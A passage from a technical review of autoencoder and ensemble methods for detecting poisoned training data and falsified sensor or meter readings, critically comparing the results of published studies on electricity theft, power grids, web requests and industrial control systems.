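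*LSTM–AttnAE* (Bao, Cong and colleagues, 2026) detects Sybil attacks on road networks, where one attacker poses as many vehicles. Its attention layer compares the time steps with one another instead of with the decoder's state, and a separate classifier trained on the reconstruction errors makes the final decision. After testing the model without attention, Bao, Cong and colleagues report that attention raised F1 from 0.96 to 0.99, but elsewhere they give the gain on the same dataset as 6%. They describe the layers after attention as reducing the size of the data, but in their final settings these layers increase it from 64 numbers to 128.

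Other studies suggest that attention helps the network without replacing the reconstruction error:

- *An Attention-Augmented VAE-BiLSTM Framework for Anomaly Detection in 12-Lead ECG Signals* (2025) found that its version with attention had higher precision, recall and F1 than its earlier models. In one abnormal heart recording, the attention weights and the reconstruction error rose over the same stretch.
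- *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) uses attention to find when an anomaly occurred, a task that is difficult with the error alone.
- *Surprised by Attention* (2026) combines reconstruction error with a score for unexpected changes inside the attention layer. On 20 sets of time series, using the attention-based score alone lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, by 0.145. Adding another score, based on divergence in the attention weights, gave no consistent gain.

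These studies all test anomaly detection, but none removes samples from a training set and retrains a victim model, so none measures how well a method screens out poisoned samples. A meter thief only needs false readings to lower a bill, while a poisoner needs samples that change what a model learns. The poisoner can choose among all the samples that would have the same effect on the model, including those that an autoencoder reconstructs accurately.

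### The Classification Auto-Encoder

Razmi and Xiong tested autoencoders on poison itself. They posted their paper in 2021 and published the conference version in 2023. Their Classification Auto-Encoder (CAE) adds a small classifier that predicts a sample's label from its code. The encoder, decoder and classifier train together to minimise the sum of the reconstruction error and the classification loss, so the code has to contain information about both content and class. The suspicion score combines the two:

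score(x, y) = α · reconstruction error(x) + (1 − α) · classification loss(x, y)

The classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the sample's stated label. Suppose the classifier gives (2, 2) a 95% probability of being in class A. With the correct label, the loss is −ln 0.95 = 0.05. After the attacker changes the label to B, the loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.0. If the reconstruction error is 0 and α is two-thirds, the score rises from 0.02 to 1.0. This increase makes the flipped label detectable, provided that the classifier has not learned the attacker's labels.

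Training on contaminated data has to stop early, but the decoder needs longer to learn to rebuild images. The enhanced version, CAE+, therefore adds a second autoencoder with no classifier. Razmi and Xiong trained the network with the classifier for 100 passes through the data and the plain autoencoder for 300. CAE+ takes its classification loss from the network with the classifier and its reconstruction error from the plain autoencoder.

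They used images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each task had two classes, such as fours and zeros, sandals and sneakers, or aeroplanes and cars. To imitate a model that its owner retrains regularly, they divided the data into 60 batches of 100 training images and added poisoned images equal to up to 10% of the number of clean ones. They trained the detector on 50 contaminated batches, screened the other ten, retrained the victim model on the images that remained, and averaged the results.

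The victim was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Razmi and Xiong chose it because it is easier to poison than a neural network. Besides label flipping, they used three attacks:

- The "optimal" attack flips the label and then adjusts the pixels to do as much damage as possible.
- The "semi-optimal" attack adjusts the pixels and keeps the original label.
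- The mixed attack combines label flipping and the other two in equal parts.

The optimal attack was the strongest. At 10% poison it cut the accuracy of an undefended SVM to about 60%.

On images of the digits four and zero, CAE+ flagged the ten highest-scoring samples, matching the true number of poisoned samples. Its F1 score was almost 1 against label flipping, the optimal attack and the mixed attack. Fitting two normal distributions to separate the scores worked about as well without requiring that number. F1 was lower for the semi-optimal attack, mainly because some of its poisoned images were nearly unchanged and harmless. After screening, the SVM's accuracy returned almost to its original 99% under all four attacks.

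Results were similar for sandals and sneakers, where the accuracy on clean data was 88%, and for aeroplanes and cars, where it was 73%. On the last pair, Razmi and Xiong raised the poison to 30% and CAE+ still worked. When they had clean training data, the simpler CAE was enough.

They compared CAE+ with two existing methods. The first, which discards samples far from the centre of their class, improved the SVM's accuracy somewhat but removed many clean samples. The second, MagNet, is an autoencoder detector designed for adversarial examples, which they retrained on the contaminated data. MagNet missed flipped labels but performed nearly as well as CAE+ when an attack had changed the pixels substantially. It did much better with its "reformer", a second autoencoder that replaces each remaining image with a rebuilt version before the victim model trains on it.

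Tests of the separate parts support the design. The plain autoencoder missed the flipped labels but worked against the semi-optimal attack, while the classifying network, trained alone on contaminated data, failed against that attack. CAE+ had the best average. Razmi and Xiong set α to 0.66 after comparing F1 scores for different values on their own attacks, which a defender without labelled poison could not do.

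These experiments test screening directly, but only on small, two-class tasks where every victim is an SVM. None of the attackers designed poison to evade CAE+.

Razmi and Xiong also excluded backdoor attacks, and their results may not extend to these attacks. If an attacker stamps a white square on a picture of a seven and labels it zero, the label fits the picture badly, so the classification loss should be high at first. But a classifier that trains on many such pictures can learn that the square means zero, and the loss would then fall. Early stopping might prevent this, or it might come too late.

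### Later work

*Poisoning-Attack Detection Using an Auto-encoder for Deep Learning Models* (El Moadine, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2023) later used an autoencoder to address both label flipping and attacks that add a pattern to the data.

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) developed *AutoDetect* for military object detectors, which locate and name the objects in an image. An attacker places a visible patch in some of the training images and can later attach a printed copy to a real vehicle. AutoDetect cuts each image into slices and uses the slices' reconstruction errors to separate poisoned images from clean ones. Slicing probably helps because a patch adds little to the average error of a whole image. For example, if a patch covers 1% of the image and has an error of 0.25 per pixel, against 0.01 elsewhere, the average rises only from 0.010 to 0.012. A slice that the patch fills has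 an error of 0.25.

Liezenga and colleagues report that AutoDetect outperformed the existing methods they tried and used less time and memory. Its autoencoder can train on images from outside the military domain, which is useful where clean examples are scarce. But their own dataset was small, and the attack worked only when they poisoned a substantial part of it. AutoDetect is also designed to detect conspicuous patches, so these results are little evidence that it would detect subtle changes to pixels.

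An autoencoder can also clean samples instead of removing them, as MagNet's reformer does. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) applies this to images altered so that models trained on them perform badly on normal data. When the code is very restricted, the rebuilt image x̂ leaves out most of the alteration, which stays in the residual, x − x̂. A defender can then train on the rebuilt images, though these also lack any useful detail that the code leaves out.

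*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) argues that filtering and relabelling methods for flipped labels scale poorly to large or high-dimensional datasets. Its method, FLORAL, trains the victim model to withstand poisoned labels but does not produce a cleaned dataset. Other researchers compute the reconstruction error on a model's internal activations instead of on the samples. *FedNIA* (2025), for example, does this to filter out poisoned updates when many participants train a model together.

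Attackers can poison the autoencoder too. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) tested backdoors against autoencoders that check whether new software still resembles their training data. Adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. According to the paper, the network has to keep the poisoned samples distinct to rebuild them, so when the region of the code space near harmless software fills up, it places samples with the trigger further away, where they look more suspicious.

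## Combining detectors in parallel and in series

Different detectors miss different kinds of poisoned samples. In Razmi and Xiong's tests, a plain autoencoder missed flipped labels and a network with a classifier failed against altered pixels, but a weighted sum of the two scores worked against both attacks. An ensemble likewise combines several detectors. In a parallel ensemble, each detector scores the sample separately, and the defender averages the scores or takes a vote. In a sequential ensemble, each network processes the output of the one before it.

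### When averaging and voting help

Suppose each of n detectors gives a sample the right score plus a random error. The errors average out to zero over many samples, each has variance s², and any two of them have correlation r. To get the variance of the averaged score, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by n²:

variance = (n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²) / n² = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/n

For three detectors:

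- With r = 0, the variance is s²/3 = 0.33s², and the typical error (the standard deviation) falls by 42%.
- With r = 0.9, the variance is 0.9s² + 0.1s²/3 = 0.93s², and the typical error falls by only 3%.

More detectors hardly help in the second case, because the variance cannot fall below 0.9s². A defender gains more from adding one detector that makes different mistakes than from adding many similar ones.

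The formula covers only random error. If every detector scores a type of sample too low, the average will be too low as well. *A Novel DDPM-based Ensemble Approach for Energy Theft Detection in Smart Grids* (2023), for example, compares four existing detectors on seven types of simulated theft for one electricity customer. Three score a day's readings by reconstruction error and the fourth by forecasting error. On one type, which probably replaces the readings with the customer's average consumption, all four detected nothing, even with a cut-off that allowed 10% false alarms. A flat line is easy to reconstruct and predict, so all four probably gave it low scores.

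Averaging also requires a common scale. A reconstruction error can run into the hundreds while a classifier's probability stops at 1, so the defender has to rescale the scores or the largest numbers will dominate. Voting avoids this problem. Suppose three detectors each flag 80% of poisoned samples and 10% of clean ones, and their errors are independent. A majority vote then flags:

poisoned: 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

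clean: 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028

A majority vote among three detectors improves both the detection rate and the false alarm rate if their errors are independent and each detector is usually right. If the detectors always make the same mistakes, the vote changes nothing. Voting lowers the detection rate for poison that each detector usually misses. For example, if each independently finds 30% of a stealthier type, the majority finds only 22%. Removing every sample that at least one detector flags would raise detection of the stealthy type to 66%, but it would also raise the false alarm rate to 27%.

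Detectors that train on the same contaminated data are unlikely to have independent errors, since the same wrong labels bias them all in the same way. Training each model on a separate part of the data reduces this problem, and some defences train victim models this way.

### Networks in series

A chain of three networks computes h(g(f(x))). The defender can train each network for its own task and then connect them, or train the whole chain end to end. End-to-end training measures the loss only at the final output and passes corrections back through all three networks. The early networks then learn to produce whatever output is most useful to the later ones.

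A chain of detectors does not average out errors. If the first network discards evidence, the others cannot recover it. But the later networks can learn to correct regular mistakes by the earlier ones and build on features that no single network would have found. A chain gives only one score, so the defender can't look for samples on which the detectors disagree.

The layout and the training method are separate choices. Parallel networks can also be trained end to end if a shared final layer merges their outputs. Comparisons between parallel and series designs often change the layout and the training method at once, which makes the results hard to interpret.

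### The electricity-theft ensemble

*Robust Electricity Theft Detection Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Smart Grids* presents the best-known combination of recurrent networks and autoencoders. Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues, who also built the attention autoencoder for electricity theft, used the same readings from 3,000 Irish homes and the same six simulated thefts. The table gives the formula for each theft, where E(d, t) is the true consumption on day d in period t, and T is the number of periods in a day.

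| Theft | Reported reading |
|---|---|
| Constant reduction | α · E(d, t), with one fraction α |
| Varying reduction | β(d, t) · E(d, t), with a fraction that changes over time |
| Bypass | 0 during a chosen interval, E(d, t) otherwise |
| Flat average | the day's average |
| Varying average | β(d, t) times the day's average |
| Reversal | E(d, T − t + 1) |

The flat average and the reversal leave the day's total unchanged, so they save the thief money only if the price of electricity varies during the day.

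Each sample is one home's readings for one day, labelled honest or theft. To poison the training data, the researchers changed theft labels to honest for 10%, 20% or 30% of the customers. This imitates a utility whose training data includes undetected thieves labelled as honest. They chose this range because existing detectors missed between 6% and 20% of thefts in their tests on clean data, and they regarded 30% as an extreme case.

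They tested seven single detectors and two ensembles. The parallel ensemble averages the outputs of the attention autoencoder, a GRU classifier and a feed-forward network (a plain network without memory), then passes the average through a final layer. The sequential ensemble works as follows:

1. The attention autoencoder, with three LSTM layers in the encoder and three in the decoder, reads a day of readings and produces a new sequence.
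2. Eight GRU layers of 300 units each process the new sequence.
3. A dense layer of 500 units and an output layer convert the result into a probability p that the day is a theft.
4. Training compares p with the label y (1 for theft, 0 for honest) and adjusts the weights of every layer to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

When a real theft carries the label "honest", training therefore pushes its probability of theft down.

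The next table gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate, both in per cent, at each level of poisoning.

| Detector | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 90.8 / 9.3 | 86.5 / 13.5 | 81.6 / 18.5 | 76.0 / 24.4 |
| GRU classifier | 92.4 / 6.8 | 88.3 / 10.8 | 83.7 / 15.3 | 78.5 / 20.6 |
| Attention autoencoder | 94.1 / 5.2 | 90.2 / 9.2 | 85.8 / 13.5 | 80.8 / 18.4 |
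| Averaging ensemble | 94.6 / 4.8 | 91.3 / 8.6 | 87.1 / 12.9 | 81.3 / 17.8 |
| Series ensemble | 95.2 / 2.9 | 94.3 / 3.7 | 93.3 / 4.7 | 92.2 / 5.8 |

At 30% poisoning, the series ensemble's detection rate had fallen by 3.0 percentage points, while the rates of the autoencoder and the averaging ensemble had each fallen by 13.3. The series ensemble's false alarm rate doubled but stayed below 6%.

Averaging added only half a percentage point to the autoencoder's detection rate, both on clean data and at 30% poisoning. At 30% poisoning, the averaging ensemble detected 81.3% of thefts, whereas a majority vote of its three members would have detected about 88% if their errors had been independent. This comparison is rough because the ensemble doesn't take a vote, but the gap suggests that the members mostly missed the same thefts.

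*Deep Recurrent Electricity Theft Detection in AMI Networks* (2018), which describes an earlier GRU detector, argues that a detector trained on many customers resists contamination better because it doesn't depend on any one customer's data. Takiddin and colleagues tested this claim by comparing detectors trained on all customers with detectors trained on one customer each. At 30% poisoning, the pooled autoencoder lost 13.3 points and the single-customer version lost 15.3. The pooled GRU lost 13.9 points and the single-customer GRU lost 15.8. Pooling therefore reduced the loss by only about two points.

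### Why did the series ensemble hold up?

Takiddin and colleagues attribute the result to the autoencoder separating normal from abnormal behaviour, the GRU layers extracting further features from the rebuilt data, and the dense layer making the decision.

The explanation doesn't match how the network was trained. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reconstruct days without theft, and it detects theft because it reconstructs days with theft poorly. In the series ensemble, the only loss is the final classification error, so nothing trains the autoencoder to make its output resemble its input. It keeps the shape of an autoencoder but no longer detects theft through reconstruction error. The complete network is a deep recurrent classifier with a narrow section near the front.

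A working autoencoder in that position might even harm detection. The GRU layers receive only the reconstructed day, so they can't compare it with the original. If a thief reports zero consumption all evening and the autoencoder fills in a normal evening peak, the GRU layers receive what looks like an ordinary day. End-to-end training avoids this problem because it lets the autoencoder stop reconstructing and pass on whatever helps identify theft.

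The labels may explain part of the tolerance. The single autoencoder is meant to train on honest days, but the poisoned labels add thefts to that set, and it has no correctly labelled thefts to compare them with. The series ensemble does. Suppose a share p of the days with a given pattern are thefts, and 30% of those thefts are mislabelled. The share labelled as theft is then 0.7p. A classifier that learns these shares accurately and flags anything above one half will flag the pattern if p is above 0.71, rather than 0.5 with correct labels. It still catches patterns that nearly always indicate theft, so a loss of three points is not surprising.

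But the GRU and feed-forward classifiers also saw thefts with correct labels, and they lost 14 to 15 points. They may have memorised the wrong labels, although one would expect a larger network such as the series ensemble to memorise more. The advantage seems to need something that the single classifiers lacked, and the study can't identify it because the series ensemble differs from them in several ways:

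- It is deeper. Judging by the layer sizes, the GRU layers add roughly four million weights to an autoencoder of about five million.
- It trains all its parts together, while the averaging ensemble combines separate models. The averaging ensemble contains the same types of network, so the number of weights alone cannot explain why it did worse.
- It places the parts in a particular order.

The researchers could have separated these factors with an ablation, removing or changing one part at a time. They could have reversed the order, replaced the autoencoder with ordinary LSTM layers, or trained the parallel networks end to end. They didn't report any of these tests or how much the results vary between training runs.

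### Problems with the data and the false alarms

Each honest day produces six stolen versions, so stolen versions outnumber honest days. The researchers corrected this with ADASYN, which creates artificial samples of the smaller class by interpolating between similar real ones. For detectors that train on both classes, they did this before splitting the data into training and test sets. An artificial honest day in the test set can therefore lie between two real days in the training set, which makes it easier to classify than a new customer's day. If they kept all six versions of every day, about five in six of the honest samples were artificial.

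The series ensemble trains on both classes, so it presumably benefited from this leak. For the single autoencoder, the researchers split the data first and created artificial honest days only in the test set. The two detectors were therefore tested on differently prepared data, which may explain part of the gap between them. The leak can't explain the entire gap, because the GRU and feed-forward classifiers had the same advantage and still did badly under poisoning.

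The false alarm rates are harder to explain. Labelling thefts as honest should make a classifier less likely to flag anything, so it should miss more thefts but raise fewer false alarms. In the study, false alarms rose with poisoning for every detector, and for the single detectors they rose about as much as missed thefts. At 30% poisoning, the GRU missed 21.5% of thefts and flagged 20.6% of honest days. Flipping labels in both directions would normally raise both error rates by similar amounts, but the study describes only flipping thefts to honest. A different cut-off at each level of poisoning could also explain the result, but the paper doesn't report one.

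### Theft detection is not screening

The rates in the table are for detecting days of electricity theft in the test set. Takiddin and colleagues do not report how many poisoned training samples any detector found, so the series ensemble's 92.2% is not a detection rate for poison. They present the lack of a filtering stage as an advantage because it saves the utility a step.

The ensemble might still be useful for screening. A utility could train it on part of the suspect data, apply it to the rest, and review the days labelled honest that it scored as theft. If the wrong labels had little effect on its training, its scores should contradict many of the wrong labels in the rest of the data. But someone would have to test this by counting the flipped labels it found and retraining a victim model on the filtered data.

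The poisoning in the study is also mild for the number of labels it flips, because the flips represent thefts that the utility overlooked rather than labels chosen to do the most damage. An attacker who knew the detector could concentrate the wrong labels on one or two types of theft. If 30% of all theft labels are wrong and all the errors fall on two of the six types, 90% of the labels for those two types are wrong. A classifier that learned these labels accurately would treat both types as honest but still detect about two-thirds of thefts overall.

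### Later versions of the theft detector

The same researchers, Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin, reused the series design in *Robust Detection of Electricity Theft Against Evasion Attacks in Smart Grids*, replacing the eight GRU layers with six LSTM layers. They tested the network against evasion attacks, which alter the readings submitted to a trained detector but not its training data, so this is not a test of poisoning.

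The attacks lower the reported consumption and use the detector's own gradients to make the result look honest. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, makes one change of size ε to each reading:

reported reading = E − ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

A second method takes several smaller steps and limits the total change. The researchers designed the strongest method, which varies the step size according to the average of the neighbouring readings and does not limit the total change. When samples from this attack made up 15% of the test data, the series ensemble's detection rate fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, and the single autoencoder's fell from 94.1% to 76.7%.

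False alarms rose here too, from 2.3% to 7.9% for the series ensemble and from 5.2% to 23.2% for the autoencoder. This is odd, because adding disguised thefts to a test set can't change how a trained detector scores the honest days. The increase would make sense if the researchers had created new artificial honest days or reset the cut-offs for each test, but they don't report doing either. Until someone explains the increase, the false alarm rates in both studies deserve little weight.

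Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin, in *Detection of Electricity Theft False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids*, combined equal parts of ordinary theft, evasion and poisoning, which together made up 15%, 25% or 50% of the data.

| Detector | 15% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention autoencoder | 87.1 / 12.5 | 80.5 / 20.4 | 71.3 / 28.9 |
| Series ensemble | 92.7 / 5.5 | 90.4 / 8.1 | 87.6 / 11.2 |

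The cells again show detection and false alarm rates in per cent. Detection fell by 5.1 percentage points for the series ensemble and 15.8 for the autoencoder between the lowest and highest levels. Poisoned samples were only about a sixth of the data even at the highest level. Because all three attacks increased together, the results don't show how much of the loss came from poisoning. The study doesn't include an averaging ensemble or any test of the separate parts.

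### The same chain without labelled attacks

Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Autoencoder-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Against Data Poisoning*, moved from household meters to the power grid. They simulated grids with 14, 39 and 118 buses, the points where power lines, generators and consumers connect. The attacker falsifies power measurements at the buses by changing them slightly or replacing them with genuine earlier readings. As in the theft study, poisoning means some of these attacks are labeled normal in the training data. The researchers state that the attacker needs no special skill or knowledge of the detector.

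One baseline is a modified series ensemble that trains only on data labelled normal and detects attacks by reconstruction error. The table gives detection rates without poison and with 30% poison.

| Detector | 14 buses | 39 buses | 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM classifier | 74.4% → 56.1% | 76.0% → 59.3% | 80.1% → 66.8% |
| Series ensemble | 82.8% → 69.0% | 84.6% → 72.8% | 87.9% → 78.0% |
| Graph classifier | 89.7% → 79.5% | 91.8% → 82.2% | 96.1% → 87.2% |
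| Graph autoencoder | 93.2% → 90.0% | 95.4% → 92.8% | 99.1% → 97.5% |

The series ensemble lost between 10 and 14 points, compared with three in the theft study. On the smallest grid, it lost about as many points as the single autoencoder had on the household data. Joining an autoencoder to recurrent and dense layers is evidently not enough to make a detector robust. The lack of labelled attacks may be the reason, which would support the view that the original ensemble worked because it was a classifier. But the data, the attacks and the network size also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

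The group's new detector, the graph autoencoder, lost at most 3.2 points. It combines LSTM units and attention with graph convolution, which mixes the measurements at each bus with those at connected buses. A false reading can follow a plausible pattern over time and still conflict with nearby readings. This conflict probably makes the false reading harder to reconstruct, even for a network trained on similar attacks.

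Takiddin and colleagues attribute the tolerance to the network's ability to learn the relevant features from the truly normal samples. But the training loss does not distinguish those samples from the poisoned ones, so the network can fit the normal ones better only if they are more common or easier to reconstruct. The graph classifier also used the connections between buses but lost 9 to 10 points, so graph convolution alone was not enough to provide the tolerance. The classifier lacked recurrence and attention and was trained on labelled attacks, and the study does not test these differences separately.

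"Strategic replays", which replace a run of high readings with an earlier run of low ones or the reverse, were harder to detect than small random changes. With 30% poison on the 14-bus grid, the graph autoencoder detected 87.1% of the replays and 93.0% of the random changes. The series ensemble detected 63.3% of the replays and 74.0% of the random changes. The replayed values are all genuine readings in their original order, so they give a detector fewer signs of tampering.

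In a further test, the researchers generated poison with three methods, including two from the evasion study. At 30% poison, the graph autoencoder detected 90% to 96% of attacks, and the series ensemble detected 72% to 77%. Like the tools behind CodeGarrison's data, these methods are designed to fool a model that has already been trained. The group has not tested poison designed to do the most harm during training in any of its studies.

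No independent group appears to have replicated the series ensemble's result on poisoned data. Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin co-wrote all four studies, and the three on electricity theft use the same Irish readings and six theft functions.

### A parallel ensemble for web attacks

*Detecting Zero-Day Web Attacks Using One-Class Ensemble Classifiers* (Babaey and Faragardi, 2025) combines an LSTM autoencoder, a GRU autoencoder and a stacked autoencoder (one made of ordinary layers) in parallel to detect malicious requests to websites. The detector trains only on normal requests and is meant to catch previously unseen types of attack. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

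The detector first replaces each word in a request with a code for the kinds of characters in it, such as capitals or digits, and turns the codes into a sequence of 50 numbers. Each of three autoencoders compresses the sequence to 25 numbers and rebuilds it. A dense layer then merges the three rebuilt sequences into one. If the average absolute difference between the merged sequence and the original exceeds 4.09, the detector flags the request.

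| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 88.4% | 1% |
| GRU autoencoder | 88.4% | 1% |
| Stacked autoencoder | 66.7% | 0.6% |
| Ensemble | 97.5% | 0.2% |

The LSTM and GRU autoencoders have almost identical detection rates, and each wrongly flagged 14 of the 1,299 normal requests. Because the two networks are similar and were trained on the same data, they probably made many of the same mistakes, though the equal totals don't prove it. Even if all three autoencoders had made independent errors, a majority vote would have detected only about 92% of the attacks.

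The ensemble's 97.5% therefore can't come from simple voting. The dense layer learns how to combine the three outputs, and Babaey and Faragardi appear to have trained the whole ensemble as one network. If so, it is a larger autoencoder with three branches, and its gain over the separate models may come from joint training. In the theft study, the series ensemble was also trained jointly, while the parallel one combined separate models. The two studies suggest that joint training may matter more than whether the parts are connected in parallel or in series, though neither tests this directly.

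The test conditions were fairly favourable. Babaey and Faragardi removed ambiguous anomalies from the dataset and chose the cut-off through repeated trials, partly based on which attacks a higher one would miss. The precision of 99.99% mostly reflects a test set in which more than 97% of the requests were malicious. The false alarm rate is based on three errors among 1,299 normal requests.

The ensemble was not tested on poisoned training data. All three autoencoders learn from the same requests, so an attacker who added malicious requests to that set could teach all three to reconstruct the attack accurately. The merging layer would also learn from the contaminated data, with no labelled attacks to correct it.

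## Clean reference data, thresholds and rare poison

Babaey and Faragardi train their autoencoders on web requests that someone has already judged to be normal. Most detectors need a clean reference set like this, either to learn what ordinary samples look like or to set the score above which a sample counts as suspicious. This requirement is circular when the defender suspects the data, because any subset taken from it may also contain poison, and the detector is needed to find the clean part.

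### Poison in the reference set

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) added poisoned samples to the reference sets of five defences and measured the effect. Only one of the five, the frequency detector, screens training samples. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove a backdoor from a trained model, MNTD detects whether a trained model contains one, and MW-Net trains a classifier on data with many wrong labels.

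| Defence | Poison in reference set | Measure | Clean reference set | Poisoned reference set | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Detection rate | 99.95% | 3% | 50% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | AUC | 0.999 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 13% | 82% | 97% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 19% | 63% | 97% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91% | 82% | 70% |

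AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, is the probability that a backdoored model gets a higher score than a clean one.

Zeng and colleagues overstate their results when they write in their abstract that all five defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% of poison in the reference set, a claim Han and colleagues repeated in 2026. Only I-BAU failed below 1%. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, and Neural Cleanse at 3%. MW-Net lost nine points of accuracy at 20% but was still 12 points better than no defence. The comparison includes only one level of contamination for each defence, so it doesn't show whether the decline is sudden or gradual.

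The frequency detector's result is still serious. A defender who draws 100 samples at random from a dataset with 1% poison has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one poisoned sample, and one was enough to cut the detection rate from almost 100% to 3%.

Inspecting the reference set by hand helps against some attacks. The 48 professional annotators who missed over 86% of the poisons with altered content and intact labels were taking part in Zeng and colleagues' study. They did much better on flipped labels, missing only 8%, and they wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images. In each test set, 10% of the images were poisoned. For flipped labels, the poisoned share of the images that passed inspection would therefore be about:

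(0.1 × 0.083) / (0.1 × 0.083 + 0.9 × 0.909) = 1.0%

For altered images with intact labels, the same calculation gives 9.5%, so inspection would remove almost none of the contamination.

Zeng and colleagues also tried five automatic methods, each of which scores how unusual an image is. They kept the 100 least unusual images in each class of CIFAR-10 as the reference set. Against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack, a random choice would have produced 90 clean images in the target class, but one method produced none. That method measures each image's distance from a typical member of the class, which it reconstructs from a model trained on the contaminated data. The model had probably learned the trigger as the most typical feature of the class, so the poisoned images looked like the best examples of the class.

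### Finding a clean subset

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean samples will fit poisoned ones badly. It looks for the subset B that maximises the total loss on everything left out:

Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over all samples z outside B

Here θ(B) is the model trained on B, and L is its loss on a sample. Testing every possible subset would take far too long, so Meta-Sift approximates the search:

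1. Train a classifier on all the data for one pass.
2. Use a small second network to turn each sample's loss into a weight between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the second network to increase the loss on the samples with low weights, and update the classifier using the new weights.
4. Repeat the procedure with several random starts, average the weights, and keep the samples with the highest weights in each class.

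Zeng and colleagues report that the chosen subset was entirely clean under a wide range of attacks. The method assumes that poisoned samples are a minority and differ enough from clean ones to raise the loss. Its task is easier than screening, because it can leave out many clean samples as long as it keeps no poisoned ones. In Han and colleagues' Bullseye Polytope test, its detection rate was only 17%. This is therefore consistent with Zeng and colleagues' result, but it means that success at picking a clean subset is not evidence of a high detection rate.

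Carefully checking that training samples are clean takes a lot of work. De-Pois, one of the defences that Han and colleagues survey, assumes by default that the defender has verified 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Its F1 score falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrinks towards 0.5%. Han and colleagues point out that checks thorough enough to confirm clean samples will also find some poisoned ones, and their detector, SAGE, uses both kinds of sample.

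Known bad examples can help an autoencoder too. Angiulli, Fassetti and Ferragina (2023), in *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples*, note that autoencoders often learn to reconstruct anomalies well, especially when the training data contain some. They changed the training loss so that the network reconstructs ordinary samples normally but turns labelled anomalies into their negatives:

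loss(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² for an ordinary sample

loss(x) = λ‖(1 − x) − x̂‖² for a labelled anomaly

The constant λ sets the weight given to the anomalies. The suspicion score is still the ordinary reconstruction error, which is now large for anything the network treats as an anomaly.

In one test, the digit 8 was the normal class and the network had 100 labelled anomalies, all of them 1s, 3s, 5s or 9s. A standard autoencoder had an AUC of 0.28 on 1s, so it usually reconstructed a 1 better than an 8. The new loss raised this to 0.99. The AUC rose less for digits missing from the labelled anomalies, from 0.93 to 0.99 for 7s and hardly at all for 0s. Angiulli and colleagues also report that their method coped better than its competitors when some anomalies in the training data carried a normal label. However, they tested ordinary anomalies, not ones designed to resemble the normal class.

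### Autoencoders retrained on poisoned readings

A regularly retrained detector needs new reference data each time. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tests whether an attacker could exploit this in an industrial plant. It uses recordings from SWaT, a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The attacker controls one sensor and wants, for example, to report a low water level in a full tank so that the controller keeps filling it. An autoencoder would normally detect the false level because it does not fit the other readings.

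The attack proceeds gradually:

1. The attacker reports readings that are slightly wrong, with a reconstruction error just below the detector's threshold.
2. The detector raises no alert, so the plant adds the readings to its training data and retrains the autoencoder.
3. The retrained autoencoder reconstructs such readings better, which lets the attacker move further from the truth.
4. The attacker repeats this until the planned false reading raises no alert. Genuine readings must not raise alerts either, or the operators might investigate.

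Kravchik and Shabtai calculated the steps in two ways. Interpolation moves halfway from the last accepted reading towards the goal and shortens the step if it causes an alert. Back-gradient optimisation works backwards through the training updates to find the change in the poison that would most reduce the error on the planned attack. They assumed an attacker who knows the network's weights and its retraining schedule.

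Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten attacks in the SWaT recordings from an autoencoder by poisoning its training data. They succeeded with four, but only after making the attacks smaller. One attack pushed a water level beyond its normal range by 1.21 times the width of that range, and they could hide it only after reducing this to 0.41 times. Another of the four needed no poison, because its reduced version was already below the detection threshold of 0.2. Adding two related sensors to the model blocked three of the four attacks, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 blocked the other. They concluded that autoencoders of this kind are hard to poison.

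Later that year, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) reported much worse results in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They tested seven of the same attacks, all of them false water levels. When the autoencoder read two time steps at a time, interpolation hid all seven, five of them with only one or two poisoned sequences. With windows of 10 to 30 steps, it still hid six. The exception was a slowly falling water level, which they tested at the stricter threshold of 0.1. At 0.2, one or two poisoned sequences also hid that attack.

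Kravchik and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but one likely reason is the size of the attacks. The first study used the false values recorded at the plant, some of which were far outside the normal range. The second simulated the attacks by changing normal readings by at most the width of that range. The second study's attacks are closer to what a careful attacker would do, so the first study's conclusion is not a good reason to trust such a detector.

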